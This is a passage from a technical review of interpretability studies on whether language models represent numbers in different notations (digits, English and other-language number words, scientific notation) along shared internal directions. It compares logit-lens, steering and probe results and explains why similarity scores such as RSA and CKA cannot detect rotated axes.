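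In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues examined how Llama-3 arrives at its next token. They gave it 100 unfinished expressions such as "8=5+", where the next token should be "3", and followed the vector at the last token through the layers. To draw its path, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They derived these directions from the output layer's vectors for 20 tokens: ten numbers written in digits and the same ten written as English words. In the middle layers, the path ran through the region where the English words' vectors lie.

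They then applied the logit lens to all 1,123 equations and compared the probability of the correct numeral with that of its English name. The two were about equally likely until around layer 25 of 32, after which the numeral dominated.

This result is weaker than the one for Chinese. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was much more likely than the Chinese word itself from layer 17 until layer 31. Here, the English number words only become about as likely as the numerals. In the earliest layers, a tie may also mean that the lens can decode neither token, as was the case for Chinese. The plotted path is also limited because its axes come only from number tokens. A state can appear among the English words on such a plot and still be far from them in the directions that the plot leaves out.

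The model also never read a number word in this second experiment, because the equations were all in digits. If "three" is partly active just before the model writes "3", English words play some role in producing digits. But only the first experiment gives evidence on whether reading "three" and reading "3" lead the model to the same state.

Wu and colleagues changed the models' activations to test the effect on output. Given "4=1+", for example, they tried to make the model write 2 instead of 3. They used English prompts such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word has to be "three", to compute the difference between the activations for "two" and "three". They multiplied this difference by a constant and added it at the plus sign, in layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2. They counted a success only if the model then corrected the equation by writing "4=1+2+1". As they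 raised the constant, the success rate over the 846 additions climbed above 90%.

A change learned from English words thus altered a digit without any rotation, as we would expect if the notations share directions. However, both layers are late. If the output layer's vectors for "two" and "three" differ in roughly the same way as those for "2" and "3", the edit could work by changing the choice of token. Wu and colleagues took their difference from activations instead of output vectors to avoid this problem, but in the last quarter of the network the activations may already consist largely of output directions. The added "+1" isn't strong evidence of deeper reasoning either, because once the model has written "4=1+2", it can work out the missing 1 from that text. Giving the unedited model "4=1+2" to continue would show how often it adds "+1" without the edit.

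### Where spelled-out equations lie

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, tried to separate arithmetic from language. They collected 500 ordinary texts in five languages, 200 questions with numerical answers but no calculation ("What is the atomic number of hydrogen?"), 100 equations in digits ("3*1-2=?"), and the same equations spelled out in English and Chinese ("three times one minus two equals?"). At every layer they recorded the last token's vector and trained a linear classifier to tell the 700 language inputs from the 300 arithmetic ones.

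In Gemma-2-9B, the main model studied, a classifier grouped spelled-out equations with digit equations, and apart from text in the same alphabet, with 100% accuracy on held-out examples. It did so at every layer after the embedding layer, which only looks up each token's stored vector. But the same kind of classifier also separated spelled-out equations from digit equations perfectly.

The first result is less informative than it seems, because the researchers had labelled the spelled-out equations as arithmetic during training. If each of the four sets forms its own compact cluster, a flat boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions can normally separate any two of them from the other two. A classifier trained to group spelled-out equations with ordinary text would probably have succeeded too. To test whether the model represents spelled-out equations more like digit equations or more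 like text, one could train a classifier on digit equations and text alone, then check which side of the boundary the spelled-out equations fall on.

Kisako and colleagues ran a test of this kind on harder material. Their trained classifier placed grade-school word problems on the language side at every layer, along with hybrids such as "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?". They also measured how separate the clusters were, using a score that compares the spread within two clusters to the distance between them. The score is 0 when the clusters overlap completely and negative when they separate. Ordinary text was about as far from the digit equations as from the spelled-out ones, so sharing an alphabet with the text did not bring the spelled-out equations closer to it. The researchers conclude that the models have many arithmetic regions for different kinds of task rather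 than one.

The onset at the first layer also has a simple explanation. Most of the inputs end in a question mark, and the embedding layer gives every question mark the same vector, so failure at that layer was inevitable for those inputs. One layer of attention is enough to bring in information about the preceding tokens, including whether they were digits or letters. The failure at the embedding layer therefore doesn't rule out a mere difference in tokens, as Kisako and colleagues argue it does.

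None of this contradicts Wu and colleagues, because two notations can share directions and still be perfectly separable. A classifier only needs to find the constant mark that each notation adds. Separate regions also don't imply separate circuits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), the same group's next paper, reports similar circuits for arithmetic in digits and in number words.

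### Separate, closer, then separate again

Combined with multilingual research, these experiments suggest that the notations may start apart in the early layers, move closer in the middle, and separate again in the late layers according to the notation the model is about to write. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tested Llama-3 8B on 1,000 sentences in each of five languages and found that the languages occupied separate regions in the first layers, converged towards the middle, and separated again at the end. Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English, even in the middle.

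Numbers only partly fit the first stage. Kisako and colleagues could separate digit equations from word equations as early as the first layer, but Wu and colleagues found that "5" and "five" are already close before that layer. Common, short numerals may therefore start much closer together than sentences in different languages do. There is more reason to expect numbers that take several tokens to start apart, because the model first has to assemble them. Wu and colleagues' expressions include longer numbers, but only as the first operand. They measured similarity at the last token, which belongs to a single digit or its name, so their curve does not show at what depth "forty-two" comes to resemble "42".

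Early layers also seem to matter for using a number's size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that representations in these layers strongly predict how well models answer questions about numbers. The models were only slightly better than chance at comparing two numbers in different notations, even though probes could recover the numbers' sizes.

The direct evidence for numbers in the middle layers is the similarity between digit and English expressions. This similarity peaks somewhat earlier than the similarity between English and Chinese sentences, which is highest in the middle layers. Nobody seems to have patched activations from one notation to another at every layer with a mismatched baseline, and the best causal evidence for this stage comes from translation.

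In Gemma-3-4B, Qian and Scherrer copied a vector from a run that successfully translated into English to a run that had failed. At layer 16 of 34, this made the failing run write English, but a vector from an unrelated text worked just as well, so the vector supplied the choice of language. At layer 17, about halfway through the network, vectors from the matching text began to work better than unrelated ones, so content from one language had become usable in another. The change was clearest on a reading test with four answer options. With vectors from the same question in a language the model handled well, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left it near the 25% expected from guessing.

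Wu and colleagues' logit lens results support a late split, with numerals overtaking English number words at around layer 25. The declining similarity between digit and word expressions is also consistent with a late split, although a growing common part could also produce that decline. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports a similar depth for words in other languages, with tokens of the target language emerging mainly in layers 25 to 30 of Llama-3.1. But showing a split by output notation requires asking the same question under two conditions, one in which the model must answer "7" and one in which it must answer "seven". The layer-by-layer experiments on numbers tested only answers in digits.

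Models differ in their number of layers, so the following table gives each depth as a fraction of the whole stack.

| Observation | Material | Layer | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to English can be copied (Qian and Scherrer) | Translation | 13 of 32, 16 of 34, 18 of 32 | 0.41, 0.47, 0.56 |
| Content can be copied (Qian and Scherrer) | Translation | 14 of 32, 17 of 34, 19 of 32 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.59 |
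| Specific target language settles (Qian and Scherrer) | Translation | 24 of 32, 24 of 34, 28 of 32 | 0.75, 0.71, 0.88 |
| Numeral overtakes English number word (Wu and colleagues) | Digit equations | About 25 of 32 | 0.78 |
| Edit derived from English changes a digit (Wu and colleagues) | Digit additions | 25 of 32, 30 of 32 | 0.78, 0.94 |
| Edit changes a whole numerical answer (Juan and colleagues) | Digits in text and images | 43 of 48 | 0.90 |

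The three values from Qian and Scherrer are for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in that order. In all three models, content came one layer after the default to English, though the depth at which this happened varied by about 15% of the stack. Numerals take over within the range of depths where the specific target language settles, so the last step from number to numeral may resemble choosing a word's language.

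The table mixes different kinds of evidence. Wu and colleagues chose one layer per model for their edits, and Juan and colleagues used a single reference layer within a late region where probing and patching had both shown a strong effect. These depths therefore do not mark where an edit first works. Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's vector. They caution that their results show where information becomes available at that position. The model may have computed it earlier, at another token. This seriously limits what the results show about numbers, because the notation appears in the operands.

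### English or a neutral code in the middle

Wu and colleagues' results could mean that a model turns "3" or "tres" into the English word "three", calculates with it, and translates the result back. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes a general form of this hypothesis, that models convert their input to English, reason, and then produce the target language. Alternatively, the middle layers could represent the number in a form that belongs to no language but is closer to English tokens than to those of other languages.

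The strongest evidence that English plays a central role is causal. Wu and colleagues made Llama-3 write more positive or negative Spanish and Chinese text by adding the difference between its activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad". This worked about as well as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. For mathematics, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studied 11 languages by cutting off models' written reasoning early and checking whether they already had the answer. The models' internal predictions developed similarly in every language and broadly followed the pattern for English.

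The role of English seems to depend on the training text. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, Wu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with English sentences passing through states closer to Chinese tokens. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites work finding that LLM-jp and Swallow, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese, both default to their dominant training language instead of English.

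A shared space does not need a dominant language. BLOOM's training languages are more balanced, and no language clearly dominated its middle layers, where the tokens closest to its states were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Its representations of English and Chinese translations were still more similar than those of mismatched sentences. If the models were translating everything into one language, one should have dominated BLOOM's middle layers too. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites further work in which shared middle representations were largely independent of the mix of training languages.

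The logit lens tends to overstate translation, because it has to express every state in tokens, and most tokens in an English-dominated vocabulary are English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) draws the same distinction and describes a view in which the closeness to English comes from a bias in the concept space, without any step of translation. Qian and Scherrer's experiments suggest how this could work. The signal that switched the output to English was nearly the same for every text, and adding one average direction was enough to produce it. If number representations behave similarly, a middle layer might hold

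$$h(n) \approx c_{\text{English}} + A\,z(n),$$

with a constant lean towards English and a value $z(n)$ along axes that no language owns. The logit lens would read this state as "seven" even though the model had never translated anything.

For numbers, models could also pivot through digits, an option they lack for other words. Digits appear in texts in nearly every language, and models calculate best with them. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models on the same sums and differences in several notations. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits but 36.4% with English words, and lower still with Spanish and Italian words. If the models did their arithmetic in English words, problems already written that way should be the easiest. Reading the longer English input might lower accuracy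 somewhat, but a drop this large makes it hard to believe that the models calculate by pivoting through English words.

English number words shared the most units with the digit circuit, Spanish words fewer, and Italian words slightly fewer again. That ordering would fit models that route Spanish and Italian number words through English, but it would equally fit models that have seen more English number words in training. De Varda and colleagues counted the shared units over the whole network, so their overlap scores don't show at which layers number words and digits begin to share units.

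No one seems to have published a layer-by-layer curve comparing "siete" or "sette" with "7". To test for the pivot, researchers could give a model sums in Spanish words, require the answer in Spanish, and use the logit lens and patching to check whether "seven" or "7" appears in the middle layers before "siete". The test would need sums that the model gets right, which would exclude most items for many of the models de Varda and colleagues tested.

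## Whether a probe trained on one notation reads another

Cosine similarity compares whole activations, so "7" and "seven" can score high for reasons unrelated to their value. A probe is more specific because it reads one quantity along a few directions. If a probe trained only on digits reads "seven" as 7, the word must encode its value at least partly along directions that digits use. The result depends on the kind of probe, because a model represents the value of a digit string in several forms at once.

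### Reading a number from digits

The simplest probe treats value as a position along a line. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted

$$\log_2 \hat n = w \cdot h + b$$

to activations from two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. They took each activation at the last digit of a number in questions such as "What is the sum of 123 and 456?". The numbers had 2 to 10 digits, and the logarithm kept the largest from dominating the fit. Readings correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but in no layer did even half of them come within 1% of the true number. Probes with an extra hidden layer did no better.

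A strong correlation is easy to get with numbers of such different sizes. The usual score, $R^2$, is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. The dataset had equally many numbers of each length. If they were spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only a number's digit count would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe did roughly that, giving similar outputs for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, its outputs followed individual values closely.

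Zhu and colleagues also found that a probe can read a value that the model doesn't use. At the 7 in 5678, the activation encodes 567, the number so far. When they replaced that activation with the one from the same place in 9999, Mistral-7B answered as if the number were 5698, with only the third digit changed.

Levy and Geva fitted a separate circle to each digit. For the $i$-th digit $d_i$, their probe is a matrix $P_i$ with two rows such that

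$$P_i h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d_i}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d_i}{10}\right).$$

Each probe outputs a point whose angle gives the digit. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so 9 lies next to 0. The probes were fitted to 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on 200 others. Averaged over layer 3 and later layers, they got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes for digits in most other bases scored 20% or less, and probes that placed the whole number on a single circle scored under 1%.

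Llama 3 8B appears to use these circles to some extent. Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation's components along one circle's two axes at layer 3. This moves the digit halfway round the circle, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time and a number close to it about half the time. They also magnified the reversed components by a factor of 19, in case the model also represented the number in other ways.

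A third design combines waves of many lengths. A wave with period 10 can't tell 7 from 17, and a very long wave barely separates 7 from 8, but together they can identify a number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a fixed set of waves to read the stored input vectors for 0 to 999. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, let the probe learn the waves as well. In their version, every candidate number $n$ gets a score,

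$$\mathrm{score}(n) = \sum_k a_k \sin(f_k n + \varphi_k)\,(w_k \cdot h),$$

and the highest score decides the reading. The probe learns each wave's amplitude $a_k$, frequency $f_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, along with the direction $w_k$ that measures it in the activation.

Kadlčík and colleagues decoded unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried. Accuracy fell to zero with random vectors or shuffled labels. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors hardly resemble waves. It still gets more than 99% of simple additions and subtractions right, so a model can evidently do arithmetic without this structure in its input vectors. Štefánik and colleagues extended the method to every layer and to numbers in recipes, medical codes and other ordinary text, and accuracy was above 90% in most cases.

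These results show that models represent numbers more exactly than the linear probe's poor precision suggests. They also make notations harder to compare, because two notations might share the direction for approximate size but not the circle for the last digit, or the reverse. A transfer result therefore applies only to the kind of feature the probe detects.

### Where the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from

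A feature with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 depends on the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly models' stored vectors for 0 to 999, taken in order, repeat at each period. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every pretrained model examined, including networks that aren't transformers and older systems that only produce word vectors. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

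A peak doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the remainder of $n$ after division by a period $T$, and scored them with

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. A transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85.4% on the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance after training on the same text, even though its peak at period 10 was stronger.

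The peak measures only the distances between the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on. A classifier also needs numbers with the same last digit to stay close together along the directions that separate these averages. In the LSTM, these numbers spread out so much that the groups overlap.

To find out what the transformer learns from, Fu and colleagues retrained it on altered versions of the text.

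| Change to the training text | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2% |
| Passages cut to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0% |
| Passages cut to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped with those of another passage | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

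The peaks remained after all these changes, but whether the last digit could be read depended on the surrounding words, the other numbers nearby, and the amount of context given to the model. Drawing numbers at random preserves their frequencies but removes all three signals.

Training on addition alone can produce the same features. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, and the models developed nearly perfect features for 2, 5 and 10. These numbers all divide 1,000, and each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. When the sums were small enough to fit in one token, the models didn't need to compute modulo 1,000, and the classifiers stayed near chance. Training on addition in base 15 produced features for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

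Fu and colleagues studied only digit tokens, and these signals are probably weaker for number words. "Seven" and "7" tend to occur in different kinds of sentence, and few texts add long numbers written in words. If number words have periodic features too, the model might have learned them separately, along other axes. A probe trained on digits could read them only if the model's training had also linked the two notations.

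### Separate, mixed and transferred probes

Researchers can measure cross-notation transfer by fitting a probe to digits alone and applying it unchanged to number words. Fitting separate probes to digits and words, or a single probe to a mixture of both, does not measure transfer.

If probes trained separately on two notations both succeed, the model encodes value in both. The probes' directions may still be unrelated, because each was learned independently.

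Success with a mixture looks like stronger evidence of sharing, but a single direction can read two notations that have no value axis in common. Suppose the activations for the two notations are $c_1 + a_1 v$ and $c_2 + a_2 v$, where $v$ is the value, or its logarithm, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at right angles. The probe needs a vector $w$ that satisfies

$$w \cdot a_1 = 1, \qquad w \cdot a_2 = 1, \qquad w \cdot (c_1 - c_2) = 0.$$

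These are three equations in several thousand unknowns, and they have a solution whenever the vectors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $c_1 - c_2$ are linearly independent. The resulting probe reads both notations perfectly by adding two separate signals, so its success doesn't show that the notations share directions. The result still matters for how the model might work, because an attention head could learn the same combination and treat both notations alike.

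The transfer test can fail even when digits and number words share a direction for value. For example, digits might encode value equally strongly along two axes, one shared with words and one that only digits use. A probe fitted to digits with the usual penalty on large weights would rely on both axes equally. When it is applied to words, only the shared axis varies with value, so the probe's readings change half as much as they should. Adding a few words to the training data would push the probe towards the shared axis. Poor transfer may also mean that the axes are rotated, which requires a different test.

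### How a constant offset can hide a match

How much a constant offset between notations lowers a probe's score depends on which score a researcher uses. Take a simplified model with two coordinates, where the digit for $n$ has the activation $(n, 0)$ and the word has $(n + 2, 1)$. The second coordinate marks words, and part of the difference between the notations also falls on the value axis. A probe fitted to digits learns to read the first coordinate, and gives these results on words:

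| Word | True value | Reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| four | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| six | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| eight | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The readings have a correlation of 1 with the true values, but none of them is right. The squared errors add up to 16 and the squared distances of the true values from their mean add up to 20, so $R^2$ is $1 - 16/20 = 0.2$. The same predictions score 1, 0.2 or 0, depending on whether a researcher reports correlation, $R^2$ or exact accuracy. On a logarithmic probe, a constant offset multiplies every number by the same factor, so an offset of 1 in $\log_2 n$ would turn 7 into 14 and 500 into 1,000.

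On a circle, the same kind of shift affects some digits more than others. If the points for number words are all shifted towards the position of 0 by half the circle's radius, the probe still reads 0, 1, 5 and 9 correctly, but it reads 2, 3 and 4 as one too low and 6, 7 and 8 as one too high. A shift of less than about 31% of the radius changes no reading, since it moves no angle by more than 18 degrees, half the distance between neighbouring digits. A circular probe could therefore be only partly accurate even when the two notations share the same axes and differ by a moderate offset.

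A probe trained on one notation can misread another because their activations differ by a constant offset. Subtracting each notation's average activation, computed over the same numbers, removes this offset. If the probe then reads the second notation as well as the first, the offset was the only problem. Scores with and without this correction are much more informative together than either is alone.

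### Decimal and scientific notation

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compares linear probes on decimal and scientific notation. The researchers gave models questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" and trained the probes to predict $\log_2 n$ at the last token of each number. They trained probes on each notation separately and on both together, and also tested probes trained on one notation on the other. Their detailed results are for Mistral-7B.

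Probes trained and tested on the same notation did well. A mixed probe, trained and tested on both notations, reached an $R^2$ above 0.998. Its median relative error was about 2.3%, so it would typically estimate 1,000 as about 977 or 1,023. The relative error is more informative than $R^2$ here because the numbers had 2 to 9 digits, so knowing only the number of digits or the exponent would give an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

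On numbers from scientific papers, the mixed probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.51 and its median relative error rose to 19.06%. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent along different directions. They attribute the better result on the synthetic questions to overfitting to a very specific prompt.

The transfer results appear only in a footnote. A probe fitted to decimals reached an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. Each probe recovers some information about size from the other notation, but far less than the mixed probe's score might suggest.

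It is unclear whether a constant offset explains the loss. The researchers equate $R^2$ with the squared correlation, but the two are equal only when a linear probe is scored on the data it was fitted to. If 0.56 is a squared correlation, a constant offset can't explain the loss. If 0.56 was calculated with the usual formula for $R^2$, an offset alone would have to make every number about 30 times too large or too small to produce that score.

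The position of the probe may explain why transfer was worse from scientific notation to decimals. The last token of $5.7 \times 10^2$ is the exponent, which nearly determines the size of the number, whereas the last token of 572 is also a 2 but gives almost no information about size. A probe fitted to scientific notation may rely partly on the exponent, which would cause errors on decimals. The layer could also matter, since the best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the network.

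Both notations use Hindu-Arabic digits, and 570 and $5.7 \times 10^2$ share the digits 5 and 7. The experiment therefore changes how a number's size is written but keeps the same digit symbols. If transfer is this limited between two arrangements of the same digits, it seems unsafe to assume that it works for number words or Roman numerals.

The study is best known for finding that probes identified the larger number more often than the models' own answers did. In seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a linear classifier on the last token of the question was correct 93.5 to 98.9% of the time. When the same models were given one worked example and asked for an answer, they were correct 50 to 70% of the time if the two numbers were in different notations, and made no errors if both were in the same notation. GPT-4.1, whose activations aren't public, answered 94% of the mixed comparisons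 correctly.

Part of this gap arises because the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the models were given one example. Fine-tuning the seven models on the same training questions raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the classifier's training objective raised it to 95%. Some of the worst scores also reflect copying the answer's position from the example. Llama-2-7B always chose the second number when the example's answer came second, and the first when the researchers reversed the example.

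Even so, the base models could compare numbers written in the same notation but failed when the notations differed. A single direction that encodes numbers in both notations evidently doesn't ensure that the model can use it to compare them. The classifier detects the outcome of a comparison, so it doesn't show that the two numbers share a common scale. When the researchers instead compared the linear probe's estimates of the two numbers, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other.

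### From digits to English words

In an appendix, Levy and Geva report the most direct test of transfer between digits and words. They took the circular probes they had fitted to digits in Llama 3 8B and applied them, without further training, to the English words "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14 of 32.

This corresponds to 35 of the 51 words read correctly, while always guessing the same number would give about 2%. If "correct" means that every digit is right, as in their main experiments, at most ten of the 35 can be single-digit numbers, so the probes must have read at least 25 of the 41 numbers from "ten" upwards. Reading "twenty-two" correctly requires the model to carry the tens from "twenty" to the last token, where the probe can read them along the axes that digits use.

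This is good evidence for shared directions, and a shared output alone seems unlikely to explain the result. The prompt contained only the number, so the model wasn't about to write an answer. The best layer is also in the middle of the network, where other experiments find digit and word expressions at or near their most similar.

Levy and Geva chose the best of many layers using the same 51 words they tested on, so the peak score is somewhat inflated. They give no score for a circular probe trained on words, so it isn't known whether the remaining 31% comes from different axes, an offset, or values that Llama hadn't yet put together. They also didn't try the digit-flipping edit on words, which would have tested whether the model uses the shared circles when it reads "twenty-two".

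Štefánik and colleagues fitted new probes for the words "one" to "ten" instead of reusing their digit probe, so this result is not a second case of transfer. They fitted a probe to nine of the words, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each word. Depending on the model, this identified between 5 and 8 of the 10 words, compared with 3 or 4 for the earlier design with fixed waves.

This suggests that the words have a regular order that waves can describe, but it doesn't show whether those waves use the same axes as the ones for digits. The same method identified 11 of 12 months in every model, so the order need not reflect quantity. With ten words and nine training examples, a difference of one or two words between models means little. The team could easily have tested for shared axes by applying its existing probes for 0 to 999 to these words.

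In another experiment, which matters for every transfer test, they trained one set of Llama 3.2 1B probes on digits in templated mathematical prompts and another on digits in natural text. The probes trained on natural text worked on both kinds of input. The probes trained on templates worked on other templated prompts but failed on natural text, although the notation was the same.

So a probe can fail because the surrounding text is different. Levy and Geva trained on isolated numbers, and the probes for decimal and scientific notation were trained on one fixed question, so both sets of results may underestimate how much the notations share. Training a probe on digits in varied sentences, then testing it on unseen sentences with only the digits replaced by words, would separate the effect of notation from the effect of context.

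### Pairs of notations that still lack a test

In 2020, Johnson and colleagues trained and tested each of their classifiers within one language, although their number words in four languages would have let them test transfer across languages. They left out digits so that a model couldn't succeed merely by learning which numeral belongs to which word. Because the probes for each language were separate, the results offer no evidence about shared directions.

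The ranking of the languages also varied with the task and the model. Johnson and colleagues had loosely expected Japanese to do best because its number words are so regular, and French to do worst because it counts partly in twenties, but neither expectation held consistently. Numbers on their own were at least as easy to classify as numbers in sentences. After fine-tuning, the models exceeded 95% on both tasks, so the earlier lower scores reflected what the classifier could extract from the original representations.

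Few pairs of notations appear to have a published transfer test. The two main results are in a footnote and an appendix, so there may be others in similar places.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | English words | 68.6% at the best layer in Llama 3 8B (Levy and Geva) |
| English words | Digits | None apparent |
| Decimal notation | Scientific notation | $R^2$ of 0.56 in Mistral-7B (*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*) |
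| Scientific notation | Decimal notation | $R^2$ of 0.34 in Mistral-7B (same study) |
| Digits | Roman numerals | V, X and XV misread (Gould and colleagues) |
| Digits | Digits of other scripts | None apparent |
| Digits | Chinese numerals | None apparent |
| Digits | Words in other languages | None apparent |
| English words | Words in other languages | None apparent |

The closest evidence on whether a probe trained on English number words can read digits is Wu and colleagues' late-layer edit, which may only have affected the choice of token. Training a probe on words and testing it on digits in the middle layers would avoid that problem.

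English number words mostly follow the same base-10 pattern as digits, so it is hard to tell whether a circular probe reads a converted number or just the familiar parts of the word. French would be a more informative test because its word for 72, "soixante-douze", means "sixty-twelve", and neither part names a seven or a two. If a probe trained on digits read 7 and 2 from "soixante-douze", the model would have to have converted the word to base-10 digits.

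The main obstacle to testing digits from other scripts is finding a suitable model. Most of the small models that Reddy and colleagues tested could rarely even name an unfamiliar script, so a failed probe in such a model would be weak evidence about how notations share features. The test needs an open model that can reliably convert the digits in question, and a second probe trained on that script to confirm that their value can be decoded from the model's activations.

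## Same arrangement, different axes

A digit probe can fail on number words even after researchers correct for a constant offset, because the model can encode the words' values along axes that the probe doesn't measure. This can happen even if the words are arranged exactly like the digits.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, with the digit for $n$ at $(n, 0)$ and the word for $n$ at $(0, n)$. The distance between any two digits is then the same as the distance between the corresponding words. For example, "2" and "5" are 3 apart, as are "two" and "five". But a probe fitted to the digits learns to use the first coordinate, which is zero for every word.

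| Number | Digit | Word | Digit probe on the word | Digit probe on the rotated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | (7, 0) | (0, 7) | 0 | 7 |

For the numbers 1 to 9, the digits average $(5, 0)$ and the words $(0, 5)$. If a researcher subtracts these averages and adds 5 back to the probe's output, the probe reads every word as 5, which is no more informative than zero. Turning the words by 90 degrees solves the problem:

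$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} n \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Turning the other way would give $(-n, 0)$, and the probe would output −7 for "seven". The distances are the same after either turn, so identifying the right one requires at least one known pair, such as "5" and "five".

The axes could also meet at an angle $\theta$ smaller than 90 degrees. The words then lie at $(n\cos\theta,\, n\sin\theta)$, and the digit probe outputs $n\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, this is half of each word's value. The outputs still have a correlation of 1 with the true numbers, so in this noise-free example only their size shows that the axes differ. In a real network, other variation in the activations would obscure the weakened signal and lower the correlation too.

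### Why similarity scores can't tell the two cases apart

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models without having to match model units to recorded channels. RSA needs no such matching because it compares only the distances within each system. In the common version that *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes, the score is a rank correlation, so it depends only on how the distances are ordered by size. The digits and words above have identical distances, so RSA gives them a perfect score.

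Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Let $X$ hold the digit activations, with one row per number, and let $Y$ hold the word activations in the same order, after subtracting the average from each column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

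where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the example,

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The numerator is 4 and each factor in the denominator is 2, so CKA is 1, but the cosine similarity between each digit and its number word is 0.

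The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of digit vectors. The numerator of CKA multiplies each entry of $XX^\top$ by the matching entry of $YY^\top$ and adds up the results. Applying any rotation $Q$ to the digit vectors doesn't change their dot products, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that RSA, too, essentially compares these two matrices. Both scores are therefore the same whether two notations use the same axes or rotated ones.

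Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they were comparing separately trained networks, which can learn the same thing but store it in differently ordered neurons. A difference in axes means little in that case. But "7" and "seven" pass through the same network and residual stream, where each later head and neuron reads fixed directions. The axes therefore matter when comparing their representations, and RSA and CKA discard that information.

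Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores even more differences. It finds the pairs of directions along which two sets of activations correlate best, so stretching or skewing one set doesn't change the result. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many dimensions as data points, provided the points are linearly independent. Nine numbers in a thousand dimensions are far too few for CCA. CKA remains well defined with so few points, but it can be misleadingly high. Nine random points in a thousand dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets of them have nearly the same matrix of dot products and a CKA close to 1.

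Procrustes alignment is more useful here because it produces the rotation itself. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) defines the basic problem as finding the rotation that brings one set of points closest to another. Hu and colleagues also allow a shift $t$ and one overall scale $s$, and minimise

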